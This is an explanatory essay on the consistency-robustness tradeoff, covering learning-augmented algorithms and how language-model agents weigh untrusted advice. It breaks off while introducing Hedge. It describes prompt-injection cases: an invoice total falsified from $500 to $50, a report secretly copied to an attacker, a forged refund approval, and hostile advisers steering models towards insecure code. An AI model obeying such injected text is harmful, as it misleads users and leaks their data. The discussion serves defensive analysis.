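# The consistency-robustness tradeoff when models take untrusted advice

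## What untrusted advice is and how its benefit and harm are measured

The consistency-robustness tradeoff arises when a decision-maker receives advice it cannot check. The more it relies on the advice, the better it does when the advice is right and the worse it does when the advice is wrong or hostile. Computer scientists developed the idea for algorithms that receive predictions about the future. It now matters for language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they increasingly work as agents that browse, open mail, run code and act on what they find. Strangers wrote much of that material.

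In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which of four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) to merge, or accept. One closed a security hole, and the other three either only seemed to close it or opened new ones. A second model acted as an outside adviser and wrote a sentence or two about which request to merge. The researchers showed the adviser the right answer and instructed it either to help or to mislead, without telling the choosing model. In one task, the hole was in code that forwards a user to another page after login. The honest adviser recommended the request that rejects any address outside the site. The hostile adviser called the same check "a paper shield" and listed odd encodings that might get past it, which is the sort of objection a careful reviewer would raise.

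Over ten such tasks, six models picked the right request 67% of the time on average with no adviser, 98% with the honest one and 41% with the hostile one. An agent that ignored all advisers would stay at 67% and miss the gain of about 30 points from the honest adviser. An agent that listens gets that gain but risks losing about 26 points to the hostile adviser.

### What a model's context holds

A language model's context is all the text it can use to produce its next word, joined into one long sequence. For an agent, this includes standing instructions from the company that runs it, the user's request, the conversation so far, documents fetched from a database or the web, the outputs of tools such as a test runner or a calendar, and messages from other people or other agents.

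Much of a model's usefulness comes from how readily it adapts to this sequence. In-context learning means adapting to examples or facts in the prompt without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If a user pastes in three invoices with the desired summaries, followed by a fourth invoice, the model will usually summarize the fourth in the same style. Retrieval-augmented generation builds on the same ability. A search step fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, so it can answer questions about last week's prices or a firm's internal rules. Both techniques work only if the context can override what the model learned in training.

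Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that makes a model act against the wishes of its user or operator. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice and an injected instruction tells the agent to report a total of $50. If the agent obeys, the user still gets a normal-looking summary, and only someone who opens the invoice would notice that the total is wrong.

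Developers try to contain this by ranking the sources of text. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's first Model Spec, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, assumed that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and said that any instructions inside them "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions".

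That is a sensible rule about who may give orders, but it doesn't settle what to believe. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The difficulty is telling whether the department head did approve it, not spotting a hidden order. A defence that stops the agent's actions from depending on incoming mail at all will refuse the refund even when the approval is real.

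Untrusted advice is any input that may help with the task but whose truth and intent the receiver cannot take for granted. The term covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. It depends on what the receiver can safely assume, regardless of the sender's character, so the honest adviser in the merging tasks was as untrusted as the hostile one.

### The measures

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) starts with a bank customer whose banker recommends investing the whole account in one company's shares. Trusting the banker completely could end very well or disastrously, so a prudent customer hedges. The paper gives every algorithm two competitive ratios, one for correct advice and one for advice written by a malicious adversary. A competitive ratio is the algorithm's cost divided by the cost of the best solution chosen with full knowledge, so 1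 is perfect and larger is worse. An algorithm that ignores its advice has the same ratio in both cases. In ski rental, a rent-or-buy problem that is the field's standard example, an algorithm that blindly follows a single bit of advice has the pair (1, ∞).

Some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. For example, an algorithm with (2, 10) is better than one with (4, 8) if the advice is right and worse if it is hostile. One algorithm dominates another only when it is at least as good on both measures. The *frontier* is the set of pairs that no algorithm can improve on both measures at once.

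The terms have since become standard, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), defines them formally. The *baseline* is how well the system does when it ignores the advice. *Consistency* is how close the system comes to the best possible result when the advice is right. An algorithm is c-consistent if its expected cost is at most c times the optimum whenever the prediction has zero error. *Robustness* is the worst result that any advice can lead to. An algorithm is r-robust if its expected cost is at most r times the optimum for every problem and every prediction. Robustness is usually worse than the baseline, because the algorithm gives up some worst-case performance to gain consistency.

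*Smoothness* describes how gradually performance falls as the advice goes from right to wrong. Formally, it is a bound on the cost ratio that depends on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows. A smooth algorithm may not be robust, because the bound can keep growing with the error. Nor does robustness guarantee smoothness, and Zhao and colleagues note that even an algorithm on the consistency-robustness frontier can perform badly at a small error. The *trust parameter*, written λ, sets how far to follow the advice. It must be chosen before the quality of the advice is known, and in the ski-rental formulas a smaller λ means more trust.

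The term "consistency" can be confusing because it has several meanings. In statistics, a consistent estimator converges on the truth as the data grow. People who test language models tend to call a model consistent if it gives the same answer when they repeat or rephrase the question. A model could be perfectly consistent in this second sense and still give the same wrong answer every time, even when it receives good advice.

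The definitions need some care when applied to language models, because an error in a paragraph of code review has no obvious size, unlike an error in a predicted number of skiing days. There is therefore no natural way to measure smoothness. Zhao and colleagues state plainly that no consistency or robustness guarantee carries over to the free-form text of a language model without a new mathematical model and a new proof.

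Experiments measure something weaker than robustness as defined above, because robustness covers all possible advice and an experiment can only try some of it. The models' 41% in the merging tasks was measured against one adviser limited to two sentences, and a better manipulator might have pushed it lower. Security researchers usually report three rates, which *RAISED* (2026) defines for an attacker who controls tool outputs but not the user's request or the model itself. Benign utility is the share of clean runs in which the agent completes the user's task, utility under attack is the same share when the attacker has inserted text, and attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted. All three are necessary. An agent that stops calling tools has a very low attack success rate but is useless. Utility under attack, in turn, counts a run as a success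 even if the agent also does what the attacker wanted. In another example from *The Devil is in the Context*, an injected instruction has the agent send a report to the user's supervisor, as requested, and to the attacker as well.

### An agent that is right 70% of the time

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose an agent picks the right pull request 70% of the time on its own, good advice is always right, and bad advice is always wrong. With probability p, the agent merges the pull request the adviser recommends. Otherwise, it merges its own choice.

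With good advice, its accuracy is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.3p. With bad advice, its accuracy is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7(1 − p).

| Chance of following the adviser (p) | Accuracy with good advice | Accuracy with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 92.5% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

The middle column shows the agent's consistency and the right-hand column its robustness, both measured as accuracy, so higher is better. The coin serves as the trust parameter, with p equal to 1 − λ. For each point of accuracy the agent gains on good advice, it loses two and a third points on bad advice. It loses more than it gains because it is already competent, so it can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70. An agent that guessed blindly among the four requests would gain three points on good advice for each point it lost on bad advice.

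Now let the adviser be honest with probability q. The agent's overall accuracy is

q(0.7 + 0.3p) + (1 − q) × 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + p(q − 0.7).

Following the advice helps only if q is above 0.7, the agent's own accuracy. The same rule holds for any baseline accuracy, so an agent that is right 95% of the time alone should defer only to an adviser who is honest more than 95% of the time.

Comparing the advice with its own answer does not change the agent's threshold for deferring. If the two agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, deferring helps when the adviser is honest and the agent is wrong, which has probability 0.3q, and hurts when the adviser is hostile and the agent is right, which has probability 0.7(1 − q). The first probability is larger exactly when q is above 0.7.

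An agent that knows q gains nothing from the coin and should either always follow the advice or never follow it. An agent that does not know q can hedge with an intermediate value of p. At p = 0.3, its accuracy is 79% with good advice and 49% with bad. Had it known which adviser it had, it would have scored 100% with the good one and 70% with the bad one, so it falls 21 points short in both cases. No other p has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

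Real models do better than the coin-tosser. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six models that Robinson and colleagues tested, had a baseline of 70% on the merging tasks. It scored 90% with the honest adviser and 60% with the hostile one. A coin-tosser with the same baseline would need p = 2/3 to reach 90% on good advice, and would then score 23% on bad advice.

One possible explanation is that the model defers only when it would otherwise guess, which requires no insight into the adviser. For example, an agent that knows the answer in 60% of cases and guesses among four options in the rest also scores 70% on its own. If it defers only when it would otherwise guess, it scores 100% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. Another possible explanation is that the model checked the adviser's argument against the code. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish the two explanations, but in both the agent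 uses information that is not used when a coin flip decides, and there is an exact limit on how much such information can help.

### The two-world inequality

Suppose the adviser is honest in a good world and hostile in a bad one. Let x be everything the agent can observe before it decides: the task, the wording of the advice, the sender's name and the result of any check it runs. G(x) and B(x) are the probabilities of observing x in the good and bad worlds. The total variation distance (TV) between G and B is the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two worlds. It is 0 when the worlds look identical to the agent and 1 when x always reveals which world the agent is in.

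A policy is any rule a(x), between 0 and 1, for the chance of accepting the advice after observing x. For every such policy,

**(chance of rejecting good advice) + (chance of accepting bad advice) ≥ 1 − TV.**

The proof takes a few lines. Summing over all possible observations, the left-hand side is

Σ G(x)(1 − a(x)) + Σ B(x)a(x) = 1 − Σ a(x)(G(x) − B(x)),

because the probabilities G(x) add up to 1. The agent wants the last sum to be as large as possible. Since a(x) cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, the best it can do is set a(x) = 1 wherever G(x) is larger than B(x), and a(x) = 0 elsewhere. The sum then equals the total amount by which G exceeds B, and that total is the TV. No policy can make it larger, which proves the inequality. The policy just described attains equality, so the bound is exact.

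Statisticians have long used this result to show that some quantities cannot be estimated well. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives it from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem on choosing between two hypotheses, and *Le Cam's Method*, lecture notes by Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024), contains a short proof. The notes also give the corollary that one of the two errors must be at least (1 − TV)/2, since the larger of two numbers is at least their average.

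The proof does not depend on how the agent reasons. A more capable model may extract more of the difference that x contains, but if x contains no difference, no model can extract one.

The first case is TV = 0, where a forger sends the refund email word for word as an honest colleague would, from an address that looks the same. The two errors then add up to at least 1. The agent can accept every such email and fall for all the forgeries, reject every one and refuse all the genuine claims, or toss a coin and make each mistake half the time. The coin-tossing agent in the table is in the same position, because nothing it uses to decide whether to defer differs between the worlds.

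At TV = 0.5, the rates of rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice add up to at least 0.5. The split between them depends on whether the agent can identify some of the hostile messages or some of the honest ones. Suppose half of all hostile messages contain a slip that honest ones never contain. If the agent rejects only the messages with the slip, it accepts all the good advice and half the bad. The 70% agent then scores 100% with good advice and 35% with bad, provided the slips are unrelated to how hard the task is. Suppose instead that half of all honest advisers can produce a credential that no impostor can. If the agent accepts only advice with the credential, it rejects all the bad advice and half the good, and scores 85% with good advice and 70% with bad. Both results are much better than the one in the table, where an agent that scored 85% with good advice scored 35% with bad.

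When TV = 1, the bound is zero and the tradeoff disappears. For example, if every honest adviser signs its advice and nobody can forge the signature, the agent can accept signed advice and ignore the rest. It then scores 100% with good advice and its baseline of 70% with bad advice.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much information an agent had. With the honest adviser, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to merge the recommended request 10% of the time, and with the hostile one it merged a wrong request 40% of the time. Its two errors add up to at most 0.5, so taking the rates at face value, the TV on these tasks was at least 0.5. Most of that comes from the model's own skill with code. If the model had ignored the adviser, its 30% failure rate would have counted once for each adviser, giving a sum of at most 0.6 and a TV of at least 0.4.

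An adversary also influences the TV, since it writes the bad messages. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the common security assumption that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. Such an attacker will learn of the filter and correct the slip in half the hostile messages, so the TV drops back towards 0. The credential remains useful because the attacker doesn't know it.

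Given this inequality, a designer has two options. The first is to choose a point on the frontier based on how likely bad advice is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An agent that pays invoices should be less gullible than one that summarises restaurant reviews. The second is to obtain information that raises the TV, such as a signature, a record of where the text came from, a test run of the proposed code, or a telephone call to the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian trace the agent's difficulty to evidence it lacks when it has to decide. Getting that evidence takes time and sometimes a person's help, and much untrusted text comes from people nobody can contact.

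## Proved limits for algorithms that receive predictions

The coin-tossing agent lost two and a third points on bad advice for every point it gained on good advice. A different rule might lose less for each point gained. Computer scientists have worked out the best possible tradeoff for a few textbook online problems, in which an algorithm has to act before it sees the rest of the input.

This work began in 2018 with two conference papers. Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii introduced consistency and robustness as a pair of measures in a paper on caching, where a computer decides which pages to keep in a small, fast memory. The other paper, *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, corrected version 2024), applied both measures to job scheduling and ski rental. Its results hold without assumptions about how often the predictor errs or in what way,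 so they are relevant to advice from untrusted sources.

### Ski rental

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for B, and does not know how many days the season will last. If it lasts x days, the best cost in hindsight is the smaller of x and B. The baseline strategy for a skier with no forecast is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. This never costs more than twice the best cost, and for large B no deterministic rule (one that makes no random choices) has a better guarantee.

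Suppose the skier receives a forecast of y days. The obvious rule is to buy on the first day if y is at least B, and otherwise to rent every day. This rule is optimal when the forecast is right, and Kumar and colleagues show that it never costs more than the lowest possible cost plus the forecast's error in days. So it is smooth, but it isn't robust. If skis cost 100, the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100.

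Their remedy is to move the purchase day part of the way towards what the forecast suggests. The rule uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least B, the purchase happens at the start of day λB, and otherwise at the start of day B/λ, with both rounded up to whole days. At λ = 1 both days are day B, which is the baseline, and as λ shrinks the rule approaches blind trust.

If the forecast correctly predicts a short season, the season ends before day B/λ, so the skier rents throughout and pays the lowest possible cost. If it correctly predicts a long season, the skier rents for fewer than λB days and then buys, paying at most λB + B when the lowest possible cost is B. The consistency is therefore at most 1 + λ.

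A wrong forecast can make the skier pay up to about 1 + 1/λ times the lowest possible cost, whether the forecast is too long or too short. If it is too long, the skier buys early, and the worst outcome is that the season ends on the day of the purchase. The skier has then paid about λB + B for a season that λB of renting would have covered. If the forecast is too short, the skier keeps renting, and the worst outcome is that the season reaches day B/λ, when the skier finally buys. The skier then pays about B/λ + B, when buying at the start would have cost B.

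With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 200 if it is for a short one.

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| under 100 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| under 100 days | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

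A skier who ignores the forecast pays 199 in any season of 100 days or more, and 50 in a season that ends on day 50. Using the forecast therefore saves 50 when it correctly predicts a long season, and costs an extra 99 or 100 in the worst cases.

No deterministic rule can do noticeably better. Wei and Zhang (2020) give a short proof in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, which two earlier papers had also found. When the forecast is for a very long season, a deterministic skier must buy on some fixed day t if the season lasts that long. If the forecast is right, the skier pays t − 1 + B, which is at most (1 + λ)B only if t is at most λB + 1.

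Now let the season end on day t instead. Every morning up to then looked the same as it would have in the long season, so the skier still buys on day t, and pays t − 1 + B for something worth t. Since t is at most λB + 1, the ratio is at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. For B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the latest allowed purchase day is 51, and the skier who waits until then can still pay 150 for a 51-day season, a ratio of 2.94. The rule in the table has 2.99, so there is almost nothing left to gain. (This is the two-world inequality with TV = 0, since nothing the skier sees before buying separates the two seasons.)

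Subtracting 1 from each ratio on this frontier gives the excess over the best cost. The two excesses are λ and 1/λ, so their product is always 1, and halving the excess when the forecast is right doubles it when the forecast is wrong.

### What randomness adds

The adversary in that proof has to know the purchase day to end the season on it, and it can't know the day if the skier picks it at random. In the randomized rule of Kumar and colleagues, the skier draws a purchase day from the first λB days if the forecast is for a long season, or from the first B/λ days if it is for a short one, with later days somewhat more likely. For large B, the rule's consistency is λ/(1 − e^−λ) and its robustness is 1/(1 − e^−λ), both measured on the expected bill.

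With B = 100, λ = 1/2 and a forecast of a long season, the expected cost is about 127 if the season is long, down from 149. If the season ends on any of the first 50 days, the expected cost is about 2.53 times the best possible cost, regardless of which day it is.

Wei and Zhang proved that no rule does better than the randomized rule for large B. They treat the probability of buying on each day as an unknown. The expected bill is a weighted sum of these unknowns, so the consistency and robustness requirements become linear inequalities, and the proof determines whether any set of probabilities satisfies them all. They found that a rule with robustness γ must have consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). If γ is 1/(1 − e^−λ), the logarithm equals λ and the bound becomes λ/(1 − e^−λ), which the randomized rule achieves. The 2018 paper had slightly overstated the rule's robustness for small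 B. The correction is a factor of 1 + 1/B, which approaches 1 as B grows, so the frontier for large B is unchanged.

| λ | Deterministic consistency | Deterministic robustness | Randomized consistency | Randomized robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.13 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 | 10.51 |

Randomness helps on both sides, but near-perfect consistency still sends robustness to infinity.

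Where an algorithm uses randomness also affects its robustness. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single coin toss between blind trust and the baseline gives no robustness. If the skier trusts the forecast blindly with a probability of one in ten, and a season forecast to be short lasts 100,000 days, the expected cost is over 10,000, while the best possible cost is 100. The coin toss in the pull-request example was tolerable only because accuracy cannot fall below zero. When losses have no upper limit, even a small fixed chance of blind trust makes the expected loss unlimited.

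### Other problems have other exchange rates

The ski-rental bounds do not hold for every problem. Suppose a computer has two jobs of unknown length and must keep the sum of their finishing times low. Without predictions, sharing the processor equally between the jobs guarantees a sum at most 4/3 of the optimum. Wei and Zhang also found the exact tradeoff for this problem, and it allows an algorithm to be optimal when predictions are good and still never exceed a ratio of 2. Running the job with the shorter prediction first achieves this. In the worst case the other job is tiny, so both jobs finish late and the sum is about twice the optimum.

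The tradeoff is even milder for caching. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii showed that an algorithm can stay within a constant factor of the best cost when predictions are right, and within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the cache size when they are wrong. Ignoring predictions cannot improve that logarithmic factor by more than a constant factor.

Metrical task systems are a general family of problems in which an algorithm moves between states and tries to minimize the sum of the distance it moves and the work it does in each state. *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) proves that, in general, an algorithm that stays within a factor of 1 + ε of the total from following the advice cannot avoid a loss of robustness exponential in 1/ε.

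The loss in robustness from trusting predictions ranges from a constant factor to an exponential one. Its size seems to depend largely on how far the effects of one bad decision can spread. Wrongly evicting a page from a cache causes one fetch, while a skier who mistakenly expects a short season can keep paying to rent skis every day.

### Collapse at a tiny error

Most real advice is neither perfect nor hostile but slightly wrong, and that is where a method on the frontier can behave terribly.

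Searching a line for a hidden target shows how this happens. The searcher starts at zero, not knowing which side the target is on, and walks back and forth in ever longer trips. Given a prediction of the target's position, the searcher can plan the trips so that one of them turns around exactly at the predicted spot. With one setting of this method, the searcher walks at most twice the distance to the target if the prediction is right and at most ten times the distance if it is wrong, and no deterministic method improves on both numbers. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) considers a target just beyond the predicted spot. The searcher turns back just short of it, makes a longer trip to the other side, and walks about ten times the target's distance in total before finding it.

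Brittleness means that an arbitrarily small prediction error can worsen performance to the robustness guarantee. The searcher can make performance degrade smoothly instead by walking a random distance past the predicted spot. At the strongest setting that Benomar and Perchet analyse, this worsens the consistency ratio from 2 to 3 and leaves the robustness at 10.

Suppose a seller sees prices one at a time, each between 1 and 100, and must accept or reject each on the spot. If the seller never accepts, the sale goes through at the last price, which may be 1. With no forecast, the best deterministic plan is to take the first price of at least 10, which guarantees a tenth of the highest price. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the best possible tradeoff for a seller with a forecast of the highest price. The share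 of that price guaranteed when the forecast is right, multiplied by the share guaranteed when it is wrong, is at most 1/100. A seller who wants a guarantee of 20% when the forecast is right can therefore be guaranteed at most 5% when it is wrong.

In their method, the seller holds out for 20 whenever the forecast is 20 or more. If the forecast is 20 but the highest price is 19.99, the seller rejects that price and ends up with 1, losing 95% of the possible revenue because of a 0.05% forecast error.

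Benomar and Perchet also repaired this by making the threshold random, but that lowered both guarantees, to about 12.6% and 3.2% at one typical setting. Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* that this loss was unnecessary, because the frontier leaves the seller a lot of freedom in choosing the threshold. Any threshold between 5 and 20 preserves the 5% guarantee, because a seller who sells gets at least 5 out of a possible 100, and a seller who misses out has missed less than 20 and still gets 1. The 20% guarantee only requires a threshold between a fifth of the forecast and the full forecast.

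The original method used this freedom badly, because its threshold jumps from about 7.4 to 20 as the forecast crosses 20. Benomar and colleagues made the threshold rise linearly instead, so it reaches 20 only when the forecast is 100. A forecast of 20 now gives a threshold of about 7.4, and a seller whose highest price turns out to be 19.99 gets more than a third of it. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of two, the seller still gets at least 10% of the highest price. Benomar and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method on the frontier has a guarantee that falls more slowly as the forecast's error in price grows.

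This doesn't work in one-way trading, where the seller can sell in pieces. In *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that every method on the frontier is brittle when the prediction is the highest rate. Roughly, a trader who wants the best consistency has to sell only the minimum that robustness requires before the predicted peak, and save the rest for the peak itself. If the rate stops rising just before then, the trader has sold only that minimum.

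Elenter and colleagues suggest letting the user set the worst acceptable result for each range of actual outcomes. An algorithm then works out whether any strategy can meet those limits and, if so, supplies one. A trader, for example, can ask for more protection against a market that does worse than predicted than against one that does better.

Ski rental algorithms can avoid brittleness, but smoothness involves a tradeoff there too. Benomar and Perchet varied the day on which a skier buys after a short forecast, from day B to day B/λ, and found that the consistency and robustness guarantees did not change. Waiting longer protects against small forecast errors but does badly when the forecast is very wrong. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, if the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 100, a skier who waits until day 200 to buy pays 100, the lowest possible cost, while one who buys on day 100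 pays 199. But if forecasts correctly predict whether the season will reach 100 days only 90% of the time, the guaranteed average ratio is 1.65 for the skier who waits and 1.55 for the one who buys on day 100.

### Two months with the same advice

The adviser in these examples supplies a number, but the argument works just as well when the adviser recommends actions. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a factory or data centre that must buy a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline. The buyer pays the going price for each purchase, plus a charge proportional to the largest single purchase. The advice is a full schedule of purchases.

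In a numerical example of their lower bound, a buyer needs one unit in total over 100 rounds, and the price per unit lies between 1 and 100. The peak charge is 100 times the largest purchase. Two months both start with 50 rounds at a price of 38, and in both the advice is to buy a fiftieth of a unit in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards.

In the first month, the price jumps to 100 per unit at the halfway point. The advice was optimal and cost 38 for the electricity plus 2 for the peak, or 40 in total. A buyer who has promised to stay within 25% of the best cost can spend at most 50. That buys only half a unit after the jump, so the buyer must have bought at least half a unit before it.

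In the second month the price drops to 1. Before the drop, the buyer sees the same prices and advice as in the first month, so it again buys at least half a unit, and its total cost is at least 20 including the peak charge. A buyer who had waited would pay 3. Any buyer that keeps the 25% promise in the good month therefore has a ratio of at least 20/3, about 6.7, in the bad month.

In general, Bibbens and colleagues show that a buyer who stays within a factor of 1 + ε of good advice has a robustness of at least κ/(12(1 + ε)), where κ is the highest possible price divided by a lower bound on the cost of one unit. In the example, κ is 50.

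They also show that a buyer can do badly by taking a weighted average of the recommended purchase and the purchase a cautious algorithm would make. If a bad adviser says to buy everything in one round, a buyer who weights the two equally still makes half the purchase at once and pays half of the largest possible peak charge. A better method tracks what following the advice has cost, including the peak charge, and stops following it when the total reaches a limit. This method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In tests on historical prices from four US grid regions, with day-ahead prices as the advice, the methods that used advice came within about 20% of the hindsight optimum on average.

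I would expect the idea of a spending limit on trust to be useful well beyond electricity.

### Guidance that is sometimes corrupt

All these results depend on a definition of error that suits the problem, such as days of skiing or units of price. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) do without one in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*. In their model, each request comes with a suggested answer from a helpful guide who knows the whole future, but with probability β an adversary with the same knowledge replaces the suggestion. Setting β to 0 gives the algorithm's consistency, setting it to 1 gives its robustness, and the values in between give its smoothness.

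Their simple rule for using the guidance starts with any ordinary algorithm for the problem. At each step, it takes the suggestion with probability τ, provided the ordinary algorithm might have made the same choice, and otherwise uses the ordinary algorithm's choice. A larger τ means more trust, the reverse of λ.

For caching with room for k pages, this gives a competitive ratio of at most the smallest of 2/(τ(1 − β)), 2H/(1 − τβ) and k, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The second problem treated in detail is matching, for example of website visitors to advertisers. Visitors arrive one at a time, and each must be matched to a suitable advertiser immediately or be lost. The aim is to make as many matches as possible. The algorithm achieves at least a fraction of the best possible number equal to the larger of 1/2 and (1 − βτ)(1 − e^−(1−τ))/(1 − τ).

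The table uses τ = 1/2 and a cache of 1,000 pages. Lower numbers are better for caching, and higher numbers are better for matching.

| Share of corrupted guidance (β) | Caching: cost relative to the best | Matching: share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 50% |
| Guidance ignored | 15 | 63% |

Under these guarantees, half-trusting the guidance in caching is better than ignoring it until the adversary writes about 73% of it. In matching, the break-even point is about 39%. The threshold is higher in caching partly because a cautious caching algorithm is only guaranteed to stay within 15 times the optimum, so good guidance can improve its result a great deal. The matching algorithm is already guaranteed 63% of the optimum without guidance. The competent agent in the pull-request example also had less to gain from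 guidance because it already did well alone.

Blind trust is less dangerous here than in ski rental because the algorithm tosses a new coin at every step, and a wrong eviction or a wasted advertiser does limited damage. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that the model suits long sequences of small decisions and is of little use for one-shot problems such as ski rental. They also acknowledge that it counts bad suggestions without weighing how bad each one is, and that it assumes corruption strikes each step independently. The independence assumption fits text from the web poorly, because an attacker who controls a page controls every sentence on it and may well insert nothing harmful until the one step that matters.

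### What carries over to language models

Some of these results apply directly to language models. Suppose a model reads weather reports and outputs a single number, the expected length of the season, and the ski-rental rule with λ = 1/2 uses that number to decide when to buy skis. The robustness proof covers every possible forecast, including one caused by a hostile sentence in a weather report. Even an attacker who fully controls the model therefore cannot make the skier pay more than three times the lowest possible cost.

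However, Zhao and colleagues observe in their survey that a guarantee survives such an arrangement only if the theorem tolerates arbitrary outputs or some check enforces what the theorem assumes. The model must also have no other way to act. If it can use the skier's credit card, a bound on the rental bill does not limit what else it can spend. The consistency half of the guarantee applies only when the prediction is right, which no theorem ensures.

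The closest existing result that Zhao and colleagues found concerns algorithms that estimate statistics of a long stream of data. The theorems assume an oracle that can identify the heavy hitters, the items that account for much of the total. The experiments use ChatGPT and Gemini as the oracle, but they don't establish that either model meets this assumption on every stream.

An agent that reads a paragraph of code review and then merges a pull request does not receive its advice through a narrow channel of this kind. According to the survey, free-form advice needs a new model and a new proof.

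There is no cost function, so there is no competitive ratio. Defining one would require deciding how much worse it is to merge a security hole than to merge the right fix a week late. If the damage from a security hole has no upper limit, the agent is in the same position as the skier who might rent forever, and any fixed chance of blindly trusting the advice rules out a finite guarantee.

There is also no accepted measure of error in text. Counting false sentences, for instance, would give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong bank account number. The work on brittleness suggests that the lack of a measure matters, because an algorithm's good performance at the two extremes of error is little evidence of how it performs just next to one of them.

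Finally, the models lack a baseline with a worst-case guarantee. A skier who buys on day B never pays more than twice the optimal cost. The models' unaided score on the merging tasks is only an average over ten tasks, so it doesn't guarantee how well they would do on another. A method that falls back on the model's own judgement when the advice seems unreliable is therefore only as safe as that judgement.

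It would help if the model could at least say how far to trust each piece of advice, so that a designer could set λ accordingly. Zhao and colleagues are sceptical. The probability that a model assigns to its own words is not a reliable probability of being correct, and agreement between repeated answers shows only that the model agrees with itself. Statistical wrappers can turn outputs into sets that contain the right answer a stated share of the time, but the standard ones assume that new cases resemble the old ones, which is what an attacker will try to prevent. Even then, a bound on how often the set misses is not a bound on what the misses cost. (Learning from outcomes whom to trust is a different matter, and needs advice that repeats.)

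The impossibility results do not automatically transfer to language models. The skier in the ski-rental problem sees only a number, while a language model sees an argument and its sender, and may be able to run the code. Zhao and colleagues point out that richer information can change what is achievable, so we can't assume that the old lower bounds apply to a model that reads text, or that such a model has beaten them. The proofs follow the pattern of the two-world inequality, and that pattern does carry over.

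Agents add another difficulty because they usually work in chains, in which one model searches, another summarises, and a third acts. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying the guarantees of the parts does not give a guarantee for the whole chain. Each part's ratio compares it with the best that was possible on the input it received, and an earlier part may have ruined that input. Suppose the last model's loss is always within 1.5 times the lowest possible given the summary it receives. If the summary left out a crucial line, and the lowest possible loss given the summary is four times what it would have been with the full document, then the guarantee for the whole chain is 6. The guarantees of the separate parts do not include this factor of four. It needs its own bound at each link, and Zhao and colleagues found no result that provides one for models that pass free-form text to one another.

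## Proved limits when advice repeats and outcomes are seen

An agent that hears from the same adviser thousands of times, and sees the outcome after each task, can learn whether the adviser is any good, unlike a skier with one forecast for one season. This greatly loosens the one-shot limits. The agent can follow a good adviser almost completely and still do nearly as well against a hostile one as if it had ignored the advice.

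These results concern *regret*, the agent's total loss minus the total loss of some fixed strategy on the same tasks. Low regret relative to always following the adviser means good consistency, and low regret relative to always ignoring it, whatever the adviser does, means that robustness stays close to the baseline.

### The Hedge algorithm

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the standard method, Hedge, in 1997. It works as follows.

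1. Give each strategy i a starting weight w_i, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. For each task, pick a strategy at random, with a probability equal to its current weight.
3. After the task, note the loss of every strategy, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again, and go back to step 2.

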